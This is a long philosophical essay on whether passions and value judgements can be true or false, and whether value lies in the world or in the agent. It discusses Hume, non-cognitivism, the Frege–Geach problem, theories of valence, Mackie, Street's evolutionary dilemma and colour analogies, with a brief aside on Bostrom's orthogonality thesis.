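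Millgram explains why Hume found the premise plausible. Hume thought of ideas as something like pictures, and he distinguished believing in a golden mountain from imagining one by how vivid the picture is. Writing "belief" across the picture's sky would not make it a belief, because the word would just be part of what the picture shows. Vividness only varies in degree, and Hume had already used it to separate beliefs from memories and fantasies, so it could not also mark a picture as a desire. Someone who does not think of ideas as pictures lacks this reason to deny that desires represent things, and Millgram asks why a state could not both respond to the world and guide action, as emotions seem to.

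For desires, Hume has a better defence that does not rely on copying. A person who wants to eat a persimmon must have eating it in mind, so in some sense her desire represents something. But if she never eats it, her desire was unsatisfied, not false. This is the contrast in direction of fit again, and it supports Hume's conclusion even if his premise is wrong.

The defence is less convincing for emotions such as anger and fear, which seem to present things as a certain way. Hume would say that the mother's anger rested on a false judgement about her son, and that only the judgement was mistaken. But some people are terrified of flying even though they sincerely believe it is safe. Their fear seems mistaken even though it doesn't rest on a false judgement.

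### From passions to moral judgements

Moral judgements might be true or false even if passions are not. Non-cognitivism also requires that someone who makes a moral judgement is expressing a passion, or something like one, and not describing anything. The English philosopher A. J. Ayer defended this view in 1936. According to *Frege–Geach problem* (Schroeder 2012), Ayer thought that the word "wrong" works more like "dammit" than like "common", so that someone who says stealing money is wrong is cursing stealing rather than describing it.

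The American philosopher C. L. Stevenson added that people use moral words to influence each other. On his account, "this is good" means roughly "I approve of this; do so as well". He compared moral disagreement to a disagreement between two people going out to dinner when one wants a restaurant with music and the other doesn't. They can agree on every fact about the restaurants and still disagree about where to eat.

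This differs from the view that "stealing is wrong" *reports* the speaker's disapproval, since a report would be false if she secretly approved. It also differs from error theory, which holds that moral statements are meant to describe moral facts but are false because there are none. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*, non-cognitivists agree that there are no such facts but deny that moral statements are meant to describe them.

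Non-cognitivists often claim Hume as an ancestor and take his argument from motivation to show that moral judgements move people in a way no belief can. Pigden thinks they are wrong about both Hume and the argument. He notes that for about two hundred years readers saw Hume as a dissenting follower of Francis Hutcheson, who thought moral judgements were true or false. In a passage he later deleted from his first *Enquiry*, Hume credited Hutcheson with showing that morality depends on a "mental Taste", as sweet and bitter depend on the senses. Both this view and Hume's comparison of virtue to colours allow moral judgements to be true or false.

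The argument also requires "reason" to include every source of belief. If the claim is only that conclusions reached by reasoning cannot move us, moral judgements could still be beliefs that we form directly from feelings of approval and disapproval, much as we form beliefs about colours from what we see.

Pigden also thinks moral judgements move people only with the help of an acquired desire to do right. Michael Smith objects that good people care directly about their friends and about honesty, and that a desire to do right as such is a kind of fetish. Pigden answers with an example from his work for Amnesty International. One night he gets an appeal on behalf of a jailed philosopher whose politics he shares, and he writes the letter gladly. The next night's appeal is for a member of a sect whose views he detests. He has no sympathy for this man, but he writes anyway because he wants to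 do the right thing. This doesn't show that moral judgements never move anyone by themselves, but it plausibly explains how they can influence people if they are ordinary beliefs.

If Pigden is right about Hume, a feeling of approval is neither true nor false, but the judgement that an act is virtuous is one or the other.

### "If stealing is wrong"

Non-cognitivism has trouble explaining simple arguments such as this one:

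- If stealing is wrong, then getting your little brother to steal is wrong.
- Stealing is wrong.
- Therefore, getting your little brother to steal is wrong.

The argument is plainly valid. According to Ayer, a person who asserts "stealing is wrong" is expressing disapproval of stealing. But a person who asserts the "if" sentence need not disapprove of stealing, since even someone who sees nothing wrong with it could accept that sentence. So if the words get their meaning from the disapproval they express, they seem to mean one thing by themselves and another after "if". The argument would then be invalid, like one that uses "bank" for a riverside in one premise and for a lender in the next. This is the Frege–Geach problem, named after the logicians Gottlob Frege and Peter Geach.

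Schroeder explains that the problem is hard to avoid because we usually explain an "if" sentence by starting from what would make its parts true, and non-cognitivists say that nothing makes "stealing is wrong" true in the ordinary sense. They cannot simply treat it as a command either, because "stealing is wrong" can come right after "if" and a command cannot. "If the shop is open, buy milk" makes sense, but "If buy milk, the shop is open" does not.

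Non-cognitivists can draw some encouragement from commands, however. "Post this one" seems to follow logically from "Post all these letters" and "This is one of the letters", though commands are neither true nor false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Cognitivism in Ethics* discusses a related puzzle, Jørgensen's dilemma, about how norms can follow from other norms if inference is a relation between sentences that are true or false. If such inferences are genuine, logic can apply to sentences that are neither true nor false.

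The British philosopher Simon Blackburn tried to supply what was missing. In his first version, a person who accepts the "if" sentence disapproves of a combination of attitudes, namely disapproving of stealing but not of getting one's brother to steal. Someone who accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion then has the combination she disapproves of.

Critics reply that this mistake isn't a logical one. A woman who disapproves of gossip and then gossips has fallen short of her own standards, but she hasn't contradicted herself. The account also fails to distinguish some invalid arguments from valid ones. Suppose a tyrant will punish a village if anyone there disapproves of stealing without disapproving of getting your brother to steal. It might then be wrong to have that combination of attitudes, and stealing might be wrong too, but it wouldn't *follow* that getting your brother to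 steal is wrong. Yet on Blackburn's first account, a person who accepts these premises has the same attitudes as someone who accepts the premises of the valid argument.

Blackburn later said that anyone who accepts the "if" sentence is committed to either giving up the view that stealing is wrong or accepting that getting your brother to steal is wrong. Someone who also accepts that stealing is wrong has only the second option left. This account is much closer to how we ordinarily reason, but it assumes that a person cannot consistently accept both that stealing is wrong and that it is not wrong. Non-cognitivists have difficulty explaining why that is inconsistent.

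The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* describes one such difficulty, a puzzle about negation. Suppose Anna thinks that stealing is *not* wrong. Saying that she does not disapprove of stealing doesn't capture her view, because that would also be true if she had never thought about it. Nor does she disapprove of *not* stealing, since that would mean she thinks people ought to steal. A non-cognitivist can say that Anna has a further attitude, tolerance, but must then explain why it is inconsistent, and not just uncomfortable, to tolerate something and disapprove of it at the same time. It is fair to ask for this explanation because we have one for ordinary beliefs. Believing both "stealing is common" and "stealing is not common" is inconsistent because they cannot both be true.

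Blackburn's replies belong to a larger programme that he named quasi-realism. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2012) describes it as an attempt to explain, without giving up non-cognitivism, everything about moral practice that seems to favour its opponents. For example, quasi-realists can explain why people call moral claims true by adopting a minimalist view of truth, on which "It is true that stealing is wrong" means no more than "Stealing is wrong". Anyone who disapproves of stealing can then call "Stealing is wrong" true. Ayer held a similar view of truth but still denied that moral judgements were true or false.

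Minimalism makes it easy to say that a valuation can be true, but saying so is then less informative. If one agent at the fork says that salt is better than fruit and the other says the opposite, each can add "and that's true" without giving the other any new reason to agree. Minimalism also doesn't solve the Frege–Geach problem by itself, since non-cognitivists still have to explain what a person is doing when she accepts the "if" sentence. A more useful question is whether there is anything a valuation could get wrong.

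### What can a valuation get wrong?

Suppose a woman expects dinner at a new restaurant to be worth 8, and it turns out to be worth 5. Her value estimate was too high by 3. The estimate is a prediction, so it can be wrong in the same way as a weather forecast. (One dinner is not much evidence, of course. If half of the restaurant's dinners are worth 5 and half are worth 11, then 8 is exactly right on average.)

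The reward of 5 is harder to assess. We compared her estimate with the reward, but there is nothing obvious to compare the reward with. A thermometer that reads 20 degrees in a 15-degree room is wrong, but a thermostat set to 20 in the same room is not. The reward can be wrong if it is like the thermometer's reading and represents something else, such as how nourishing the food is, but not if it is like the thermostat's setting.

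Estimates and rewards are also less independent than the example suggests. *On Valence* (Carruthers, 2023) reports that people who expect a wine to taste good enjoy it more. If a friend's praise raises the woman's estimate of the restaurant, the higher estimate may increase her enjoyment of the dinner and so make itself partly true, whereas predicting rain does not affect the weather.

Saccharin, a sweetener without calories, is a good test of whether a valuation can be false. For most of evolutionary history, sweet foods usually contained sugar, so liking sweetness helped animals find energy. If liking a taste represents the food as a source of energy, liking saccharin is a mistake. But someone who enjoys a diet drink and knows it has no calories doesn't seem to be mistaken about anything.

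Hume's remarks about fruit don't settle the matter, because the longing he describes rests on a false belief. The man with the diet drink has no such belief to correct, and he goes on liking the drink. His liking may represent nothing, or it may be like a visual illusion, which persists after we learn the truth and is still inaccurate.

### Does valence represent value, or is it a command?

Philosophers have a similar dispute about valence in general. Carruthers thinks valence represents adaptive value, roughly how much something helps an animal survive and reproduce. He thinks it does so without concepts, much as people can see that one crowd is larger than another without counting. Luca Barlassina and Max Hayward think instead that valence is a command about the experience it belongs to. A pleasant experience includes the command "More of me!", and an unpleasant one includes "Less of me!".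 A command cannot be false, so on their view liking saccharin is not a mistake about calories or anything else.

Carruthers relies on a theory that a brain signal represents, roughly, what it carries information about, provided that this information explains why the signal has the role it does. Positive valence usually accompanies things that are good for an animal, such as food when it is hungry, and negative valence usually accompanies things like injury and sickness. Animals that choose by valence do well because of this connection. Carruthers concludes that even if valence is a command, it must also represent value.

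He then argues that we don't have to suppose the experience commands us to prolong it. When someone bites into an apple and enjoys it more than she expected, the difference between the expected and actual value is enough to explain why she values apples more highly afterwards.

The argument is strong if we accept the theory of representation, but that theory may count too many things as representations. A fire bell is useful only because it usually rings when there is a fire, yet we naturally treat it as an order to leave the building. Carruthers can answer that the bell is both information and an order. But then its usefulness as a source of information cannot show that the order is unnecessary.

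His other arguments are more empirical. If valence were a command to do something, he would expect to find it in brain areas that plan actions or keep track of goals, towards the top and sides of the frontal lobes. Researchers mostly find it in other areas, including the ventral striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies behind the eyes. This is only weak evidence against the command theory, since one part of the brain might produce a command and another carry it out.

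The road accident example is more persuasive. People often find the scene horrible and can't stop looking at it. If their horror were the command "Less of me!", we would expect them to look away. Carruthers says that bad things attract attention because it is useful to know about them. A defender of the command theory could reply that curiosity overrides the command, or that people have to look at a threat in order to escape it. But both replies add an assumption to explain a reaction that the rival theory already predicts.

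Barlassina and Hayward object that a depressed person may feel bad without feeling bad *about* anything, so nothing seems to be represented as bad. Carruthers replies that depressed people are unmoved by a blue sky or a bank of azaleas, and that this lack of feeling itself seems bad to them. Barlassina also describes a general and a saint who both feel proud when a crowd applauds them, though the general enjoys his pride and the saint is mortified by his. Carruthers says that both men value their achievements, and that the saint also makes a second, negative valuation of his own pride. This is plausible, but Carruthers can add valuations so freely that it is hard to think of a case his theory could not accommodate.

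Carruthers's theory implies that feelings can be inaccurate. He describes someone who eats chicken salad, wakes up vomiting and can't bear the thought of chicken for weeks. If a virus made her ill, her disgust misrepresents the chicken. John Garcia and colleagues (1955) found the same effect in rats, which avoided saccharin after being exposed to gamma radiation while they had saccharin-flavoured water to drink. On a representational view, the rats may have been wrong about saccharin both when they liked it and when they later avoided it, since it neither fed them nor made them ill.

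It isn't obvious what the rats' liking for saccharin represented. The liking was accurate if it represented sweetness but inaccurate if it represented energy. If it represented adaptive value, as Carruthers thinks, its accuracy depends on the animal's circumstances. For a person who already eats too much sugar, a calorie-free sweet drink may be better than a sugary one, so liking it could be accurate. Philosophers have the same difficulty with frogs, which snap at small dark pellets as readily as at flies. We can say that the frog mistakes the pellet for food, or that it correctly detects a small dark moving thing. Until someone shows what the rats' liking represented, the saccharin case doesn't show that a liking can be false.

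If Carruthers is right, Hume was wrong to say that passions represent nothing, at least with respect to their valence. But this matters less for action than one might expect, because Carruthers says that valence moves an animal only indirectly, by influencing the decisions that produce its intentions. An animal that represented sugar as valuable but had no tendency to choose what it represented as valuable would not take the sugar.

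### Is reward evidence about our values?

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on AI alignment, suggest a different way people could be mistaken about value. They take remarks like "I thought I wanted that, but when I got it, it was pretty dull" to show that we have beliefs about our own values, and they propose that reward is the evidence for these beliefs. They distinguish rewards from values and hold that a reward can be misleading evidence of a value.

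They give the example of a man who tries escamoles, enjoys them, and concludes that he values them. When he learns that they are ant larvae, he feels disgusted and lowers his opinion of them. He then hears that they are very healthy and raises it again because he already values health, although the news gives him no pleasure. Finally, he reflects that any insect in his mouth would disgust him, so he partly discounts his disgust as poor evidence about what he really values.

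Statisticians call the last step "explaining away". For example, suppose the man starts with a credence of 0.2 that escamoles go against his values and, independently, a credence of 0.5 that he has a built-in aversion to insects, and that he will feel disgust if and only if at least one of these is true. The probability of disgust is 1 − (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6. When he feels it, his credence that escamoles go against his values rises to 0.2 / 0.6, or about 0.33. If he then learns that he does have the built-in aversion, that credence falls back to 0.2, because the aversion would have produced the disgust anyway. He could treat his liking for saccharin the same way, as the effect of a built-in taste for sweetness that tells him little about what he values.

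Steven Byrnes objects that we can learn *about* something only if there is a fact about it to learn. He agrees that people's desires change as they think and gain experience, but doubts that the changes converge on anything that deserves to be called their "values". Another critic says that a person disappointed by an experience has learned something about the experience, not about her values. If a teenager's highest ideal embarrasses him ten years later, his values may simply have changed.

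Wentworth answers that the proposal concerns how people think, and that they think *as though* they had values to discover. Whether they really do is a separate question. A person can have detailed beliefs about where his dog is, and revise them sensibly, even though he has no dog. The answer is consistent, but it concedes most of what Byrnes was asking about. If there are no settled values, the man's belief that he values escamoles has nothing to match, however carefully he revises it.

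Another difficulty is that two people could receive the same rewards and draw different conclusions about what they value. One might count his enjoyment of pornography as part of what he values, while the other thinks pornography exploits a weakness in his reward system. Wentworth compares this to estimating the temperature of a gas. Even someone who knew the speed of every particle would remain slightly uncertain about the temperature, and people with different starting assumptions would give estimates that differ only very slightly. But people who disagree about which pleasures to count can reach opposite conclusions, and more rewards of the same kind will not settle the disagreement.

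Using reward in this way does not seem to help people cross the is-ought gap, though Wentworth and Lorell think it does. "I value escamoles" describes the speaker, and we need a further premise to conclude what he ought to eat.

On all these views, the estimate of 8 for the restaurant is accurate or inaccurate, because it predicts something. The views differ over feelings and moral judgements:

| View | Liking saccharin | Judging that stealing is wrong |
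|---|---|---|
| Hume, as Pigden reads him | Neither true nor false | True or false |
| Ayer's non-cognitivism | Neither true nor false | Neither true nor false |
| Blackburn's quasi-realism, with minimalism | Neither true nor false | "True" in the minimal sense |
| Carruthers | Accurate or inaccurate | Left open |
| Barlassina and Hayward | A command, so neither | Left open |
| Wentworth and Lorell | Evidence, which may mislead | As a belief about one's own values, true or false if those values are settled |

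A valuation can be accurate and still depend on the animal that makes it. If valence represents adaptive value, a rat short of sodium is right to find very salty water attractive, and a rat with plenty of sodium is right to find the same water disgusting.

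## Is value in the world or in the agent?

When a woman bites into a ripe peach, the peach itself seems delicious. She doesn't usually think her brain has given the taste a high score. If she sees a man kicking a dog, the badness seems to be in what he is doing, not in her.

Hume thought this appearance was misleading. In the *Treatise* he asks the reader to examine a wilful murder from every side. The reader will find passions, motives, intentions and thoughts, but he won't find the vice until he looks into himself and notices a feeling of disapproval. In his *Enquiry* of 1751, Hume writes that reason shows us things as they really are, whereas he describes taste as "gilding or staining all natural objects" with colours borrowed from feeling, which philosophers call projection.

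Hume explained causal necessity in the same way. When one billiard ball hits another, we think the second *has* to move, but according to Hume this necessity exists only in our minds. Stroud (1988), in *The Study of Human Nature and the Subjectivity of Value*, treats this as the best model for theories on which value is subjective. But anyone who finds Hume's argument convincing about value has to explain why it doesn't also remove necessity from the world.

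### How a score could seem to belong to the moon

In *Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes describes how projection might work in the brain. In his model, one part of the brain produces a thought and another gives it a valence, a single positive or negative number.

The score depends on how a person thinks about a thing. The same trip to the gym may score well when he thinks of it as keeping a New Year's resolution, and badly when he thinks of the gym as loud, cold and smelly.

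Byrnes suggests that the brain estimates a thought's valence by taking roughly a weighted average of the valences of its parts. If the moon scores +6 and cold nights score −2, then the thought of looking at the moon on a cold night scores +2 for a person who gives both equal attention. Some thoughts seem to be exceptions. For example, people who hate traffic like the thought of avoiding it. Byrnes thinks they may be picturing clear roads, though he isn't sure of all the details. He traces the scores ultimately to innate drives, such as the drive to eat when hungry.

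This would explain why value seems to belong to things. Byrnes thinks the moon is cool. Whenever he sees or imagines it, his concept of the moon is active and raises the score of whatever he is thinking. He therefore finds the moon cool every time he encounters it, and the coolness feels like a property of the moon. He compares this to the light in a refrigerator, which is on whenever anyone looks.

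Byrnes calls the feeling a kind of perceptual illusion and thinks it has led some philosophers to believe in objective moral facts. He apologises for explaining his opponents' view this way, and he has reason to, because explaining why people believe something doesn't show that the belief is false.

### The brain also computes distance

Byrnes's model could be entirely correct, and the moon could still be good in some way that his brain had detected. Brains compute estimates of things that exist outside them, such as distance. A person's eyes are about 6.5 centimetres apart, so her lines of sight meet at an angle of about 3.7 degrees when she looks at a cup one metre away, and about 1.9 degrees when the cup is two metres away. Her brain uses this angle, along with other cues, to estimate the distance, and she simply sees the cup as near or far.

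Variation in valuations also doesn't by itself show that value is in the agent. In the salt experiment, the same lever repelled the rats on one day and attracted them on another. But what is good for a rat may depend on the state of its body, much as the distance to a door depends on where a person is standing. Two people at opposite ends of a room can give different distances to the door and both be right.

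We need a further premise about explanation to conclude that value is not in the world. We can't fully explain the woman's estimate without mentioning the real distance, which determines the angle between her lines of sight. But suppose we can explain all our valuations without assuming that anything is good or bad independently of them. If we should also believe only in what our best explanations require, we have no reason to believe in independent value. Stroud calls such explanations of our valuations "unmasking".

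The philosopher Gilbert Harman defended this premise in 1977. *What is value?* (Tappolet and Rossi, 2015) presents his argument with two examples. A physicist sees a trail of vapour in a cloud chamber and says, "There goes a proton!" The best explanation of her remark includes a proton. Someone else watches a wet cat and says, "How amusing!" Her sense of humour and upbringing explain why she finds the cat funny, and an objective property of being amusing would add nothing to that explanation.

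Realists can reply that values do explain things, since we say that people admire someone because she is admirable. But her courage or generosity seems to explain their admiration just as well. A better reply, which Tappolet and Rossi attribute to David Enoch, is that we need values for deciding rather than for explaining. Someone deciding what to do has to suppose that some options are better than others. This is a good reason to question Harman's test, but it is less clear that a supposition we need to make decisions must be true.

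Stroud doubts the test for another reason. The test seems to rest on a faith that the world is no richer than science requires. He also points out that leaving something out of a description is different from denying that it exists. A list of the sizes of everything in a house leaves out the prices, but the things still have prices.

### Mackie's arguments

The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that there are no objective values. The English philosopher R. M. Hare had doubted that this was a real question. Mackie reports in *Inventing Right and Wrong* that Hare imagined one world with objective values built into it and another in which someone had annihilated them. People in both go on caring about the same things, so Hare could see no difference between the two worlds. Mackie answers that in the first world something "backs up and validates" some of what people care about. He seems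 right that this is a difference, but it doesn't change what anyone does, so objective values of this kind would not move people to act.

Mackie's argument from disagreement begins with how much moral views vary and how hard moral disputes are to settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's arguments for the moral error theory* gives his example of two cultures with different views about monogamy. Mackie thinks the more likely explanation is that people approve of monogamy because they live in a society that practises it. The alternative is that there are objective facts about monogamy and one culture is worse at discovering them.

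Scientists disagree too, but we don't usually conclude that there are no scientific facts. According to Tappolet and Rossi, defenders of the argument therefore look for a difference between science and ethics. Some say that science, unlike ethics, has a method for settling disputes. Others say that perfectly informed and rational people might still disagree about values. They might, but we have never observed such people, and a realist can expect them to agree.

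Differences in taste seem harder for a realist to explain. If one person loves dancing and another hates it, neither seems to be making a mistake. Most realists accept that values like these depend on people's preferences. *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy* (Kirwin, 2023) argues that realists don't have to accept this. Kirwin imagines several people entering a professor's study. The janitor notices a banana skin in the wrong bin, a botanist notices a rare orchid, and a detective sees a possible crime scene. They notice different things because their expertise differs, but everything they notice is really there. Kirwin thinks people similarly differ in which values they can perceive. When she came to like Rothko's paintings, it seemed to her that she had finally seen a depth they had always had.

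Kirwin claims only that such differences are compatible with realism. Her account works well for Rothko and for classical music, which people often learn to appreciate with a friend's help. It is less convincing for the person who hates dancing, because if he merely failed to perceive its value, we would expect him to be indifferent to it.

Mackie's other main argument is that objective values would be "queer", or very strange. They would be "utterly different from anything else in the universe", and we would need a special faculty to detect them. In his view, knowing that something was objectively good would be enough to move anyone to pursue it, which isn't true of knowing an ordinary fact.

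This argument depends on much the same claim about motivation as Hume's. Many realists avoid it by denying that knowing what is good must motivate anyone, and the patients with frontal damage give them some support. They still have to explain how a fact could count in favour of an action regardless of what anyone wants. Mackie also asked what "because" means in "it is wrong because it is cruel", given that "it is cruel" does not entail "it is wrong". Wiggins (2005), in *Objectivity in ethics; two difficulties, two responses*, takes both of Mackie's main arguments as a challenge to look more closely at how ethical thinking works.

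Williamson (2021), in *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism*, denies there is anything here to explain. He is responding to Jonas Olson, who in 2014 restated the argument from queerness in terms of facts that favour certain actions. Suppose torturing people for fun is wrong in every possible world. Then "tortures for fun" and "wrongly tortures for fun" apply to the same cases in every world, so on a standard theory in logic they pick out the same relation. If that relation isn't mysterious under the first description, adding the word "wrongly" can't make it mysterious.

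This is a neat answer, but it relies on a theory that distinguishes facts very coarsely. Williamson accepts that on this theory, if torture for fun is necessarily wrong, its being wrong is the same state of affairs as 7 being prime. He calls this "strange, but true". Someone else might take this as evidence that the theory leaves out what Mackie was asking about. The identity also gives a sceptic no reason to accept that torture for fun is necessarily wrong.

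Mackie's picture of values that would move anyone who knew about them also bears on a debate about AI. *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, proposes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means to ends. A very intelligent system might, for example, care only about making paperclips. Realists who think that people can know what is good without being moved by it can accept the thesis. Other realists may expect a sufficiently intelligent system to discover what is good and pursue it. Bostrom answers that a system might be very good at planning and still lack what it needs to grasp moral facts, so his thesis could be true even if some moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them.

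### Did Mackie think that all value judgements are false?

Mackie thought that people who make ordinary moral judgements mean to describe something objective. On the usual reading, he was an error theorist who concluded that all these judgements are false, much as it is always false to say that a woman is a witch.

Berker (2019), in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, argues that most readers have misunderstood Mackie. Mackie did call his view an error theory, but Berker thinks Mackie meant only that people are wrong to build a claim to objectivity into their moral judgements. By Berker's count, Mackie's chapter denies that there are objective values forty-six times and that there are objective *moral* values fourteen times, but it never denies that there are moral values. Mackie also called himself a subjectivist, and he spent the second half of the book defending a theory of right and wrong.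 Harman joked that this was like proving that God doesn't exist and then asking whether He is wise and loving. On Berker's reading, the two halves of the book are consistent, because Mackie thought that people create morality and can ask what sort of morality to create.

The usual reading of Mackie also leads to a logical problem, which Williamson raises against Olson. Suppose every moral judgement is false. Then it is false that torturing people for fun is always impermissible, so it is sometimes permissible. But that is also a moral judgement, so it would have to be false too. An error theorist could reply that where there are no moral rules, nothing is either permissible or impermissible, but she then has to give up the simple claim that all moral judgements are false. If Berker is right, Mackie never made that claim, and Mackie's arguments allow for truths about value that depend on us.

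### Street's argument from evolution

*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) gives the most detailed defence of the idea that we can explain what we value without assuming that values exist independently of us. Street argues that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. A creature that took danger to its life as a reason to do something, or kinship as a reason to harm others, would die early or attack its own young, and so leave few descendants. People almost everywhere think instead that survival is worth pursuing, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours.

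Chimpanzees seem to have rough versions of these tendencies. Street thinks selection worked directly on such inherited tendencies, and only indirectly on the judgements people later formed with the help of language. If we had evolved more like lions, males might feel called on to kill other males' offspring, and females might not hold it against them. She admits the details are speculative. She also starts from how much people agree, which fits poorly with Mackie's argument from disagreement.

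Realists hold that some truths about value are independent of all our evaluative attitudes. Street asks them how those truths are related to the evolutionary pressures that shaped our attitudes.

Suppose evolution's influence on our values had no relation to the truth about value. Then letting evolution shape our values was like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We could have reached the truth only by an extraordinary coincidence, so most of our value judgements are probably false. A realist may say that we have corrected them by reasoning. Street replies that we can assess a value judgement only by relying on others, and evolution shaped those too.

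Now suppose there is a relation between the values evolution gave us and truths about value. One explanation, which Street calls the tracking account, is that our ancestors did better because they could recognise what was truly valuable. Street thinks her adaptive link account is a better explanation. On that account, value judgements connect circumstances with useful responses, as a reflex makes us pull a hand away from a hot surface. People who thought they should look after their children left more descendants because the thought led them to do so, whether or not it was true.

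This explanation is simpler because it doesn't need independent values. It also explains more. People tend to favour members of their own group over outsiders, and many of us now think this bias is mistaken. The adaptive link account can explain why people have this bias, but a realist can't say that it evolved because it was correct.

Street accepts that we evolved to track some truths, since a creature that doesn't notice a fire or a predator may die. But an irreducibly evaluative truth can't physically harm a creature that fails to notice it. Misjudging the distance to a cliff edge can likewise kill a creature. A creature that judged the distance perfectly but saw nothing worthwhile in staying alive might also go over the edge, but we can explain its death by its lack of any inclination to stop, without adding that it overlooked a truth about the value of its life.

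Realists have tried to defend a connection between evolution and value. Artiga (2015) argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the three main objections to the tracking account fail. Enoch proposes a different connection. If survival is at least somewhat good, then evolution, by favouring judgements that promote survival, would have pushed us towards true ones even though it wasn't tracking their truth. This assumes that survival is good, which is the sort of judgement Street has called into question. Enoch can answer that we also have to rely on our senses when we check whether our senses are reliable. But we can imagine our senses failing that check. It is hard to see how a creature that evolved to value something else could fail Enoch's check, since it would assume that its own goal was good and conclude that evolution had pushed it towards true judgements.

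Even if Street is right, there might be independent values without our having any idea what they are. She rejects realism because she finds it far-fetched that most of our value judgements are false. Antirealists avoid the problem, because if what is valuable depends on our attitudes, it is no coincidence that our attitudes largely match it.

### Do numbers and reasons for belief face the same objections?

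Many realists reply that these arguments would also rule out things that almost everybody accepts. Tappolet and Rossi note that if we believed only in things that have effects, we would have to give up numbers and scientific laws as well as values. Mathematicians also know that there are infinitely many primes, though they didn't learn this through their senses.

The comparison helps against Mackie's complaint about a special faculty, but it is weaker against Harman and Street. Physicists use numbers in nearly every explanation they give, and it is much harder to find an explanation that needs objective goodness. There is also an obvious reason why simple arithmetic was useful to our ancestors. If two lions go into a thicket and one comes out, an animal that thinks the thicket is empty may not live long. (Perhaps it only has to track facts about lions, rather than numbers, but then its arithmetic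 at least fits those facts.)

Reasons for belief are a closer parallel. If a reliable forecast predicts rain, a person has a reason to believe that it will rain, whatever she wants to be true. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out the common reply that if Street's argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief. Many people find it absurd that what we have reason to believe could depend on our attitudes. Similarly, if no fact ever counted in favour of anything, Mackie's arguments couldn't give us a reason to believe his conclusion.

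Street accepts the parallel. According to *Street on evolution and the normativity of epistemic reasons* (2015), she argued in 2009 that realism about reasons for belief is false too. This is less absurd than it sounds, because an antirealist can agree that the forecast makes rain likely whatever anyone's attitudes are. The antirealist denies only that there is a further fact, independent of everyone's attitudes, that people *ought* to believe what is likely. She might say that people who care about having true beliefs should follow the evidence, just as people who want to stay dry should take an umbrella. A realist will answer that the evidence gives even someone who doesn't care about truth a reason to believe it will rain. That answer is plausible, and it seems to be the best intuitive support for realism in this debate.

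### The comparison with colour

John McDowell, in *Values and Secondary Qualities* (1985), objected to Mackie's assumption that objective values would have to be like shapes, which don't depend on anyone's senses. McDowell thought they might be more like colours, to which Hume had also compared virtue and vice. We can't explain redness without mentioning how things look to people, but tomatoes are still red when nobody is looking, and someone who buys paint under a yellow lamp can be wrong about its colour.

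The science of colour supports a middle position of this kind. The brain estimates colour partly by comparing the light from different parts of a scene, which is why paper looks white both at noon and by candlelight. It roughly tracks how surfaces reflect light, which is a fact about the surfaces. But a mixture of red and green light can look exactly like pure yellow light, and we group the two together because of how our eyes work.

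McDowell also saw a difference between colours and values. A red object simply causes people to see red, whereas a dangerous animal *merits* fear. This lets us criticise people's responses, such as a fear of harmless spiders. Tappolet and Rossi defend a similar account, on which something is admirable if and only if admiration is an appropriate response to it. They think emotions are a kind of perception that lets us discover values that are really there. Admiration usually comes with some motivation, so they can explain why value judgements tend to move us without giving the values themselves any strange power.

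The word "merits" is itself evaluative, so neither account explains value in non-evaluative terms. Tappolet and Rossi accept the circularity and say they aim only to show how the concepts are connected. But this doesn't answer someone who doubts that anything really merits admiration. It is also harder to say whose responses count for value than for colour. We can settle what normal colour vision is by testing how well people tell colours apart. If two people with sharp senses and all the facts disagree about whether a ruthless general is admirable, no similar test shows which of them has normal admiration.

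### Can anyone stand outside all evaluation?

Stroud uses the comparison with colour to raise a deeper problem for Hume. Someone who thinks that people project value onto the world has to recognise that people make evaluations and also hold that none of them is true of the world, and Stroud doubts that anyone can do both.

Hume says that a person who calls a murder vicious has a feeling of disapproval. But not every unpleasant feeling is disapproval, since bad food also produces unpleasant feelings and we don't call it vicious. Stroud argues that a feeling counts as disapproval only if it involves the thought that something is bad. So to identify the feeling, we must already understand that thought, and we learned to understand it by judging things to be bad ourselves.

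If a blue light is shining on a white wall, we can tell that a man who doesn't know about the light will think the wall is blue. We don't have to agree with him about the wall, but we have to know about the colours of other things. Stroud thinks we can likewise recognise evaluations we disagree with, but only because we make some evaluations of our own. Someone who had given up all evaluation could no longer recognise what people supposedly project onto the world.

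Stroud doesn't conclude that values are objective, because the view that all value is subjective might be true even if we can't consistently reach it. He compares inferring that the view is false to a mistake by the eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley, who argued that objects can't exist unperceived because nobody can conceive of one without perceiving it.

Stroud's argument is more persuasive for complicated attitudes, such as being pleased that someone has done justice, than for simpler ones. Robinson and Berridge could tell from their rats' paw and tongue movements that the rats had begun to want and like salt, without finding very salty water attractive themselves. Stroud could answer that liking salt is not the same as judging it good. But people also seem able to understand evaluations they have given up. A woman who has lost her faith still knows what it is to regard a relic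 as holy. Stroud can say that she still understands reverence because she reveres other things. To test his claim properly, we would need someone who had stopped valuing anything at all, and it is hard to imagine such a person.

### What is good for a creature

Naturalists about value think evaluative facts are natural facts, the kind the sciences study. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated, that milk would make him feel worse, or that clear fluids would help. If he knew all the relevant facts about himself, he would want himself to want clear fluids. On Railton's view, clear fluids are therefore good for him, even though he doesn't want them. The state of his body and the effect each drink would have on it make this true.

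Street doesn't count Railton's view as realism, because it still makes a person's good depend on her attitudes. Suppose that Ann would want to want a long life if she were fully informed. Then a long life is good for her on Railton's view. But if her attitudes changed enough, she might no longer want to want it however much she knew, and it would stop being good for her. Realists, by Street's definition, have to say that a long life would be good for Ann even then. Street thinks that they face the dilemma again, because they must explain how we came to track the facts that "good" is supposed to name.

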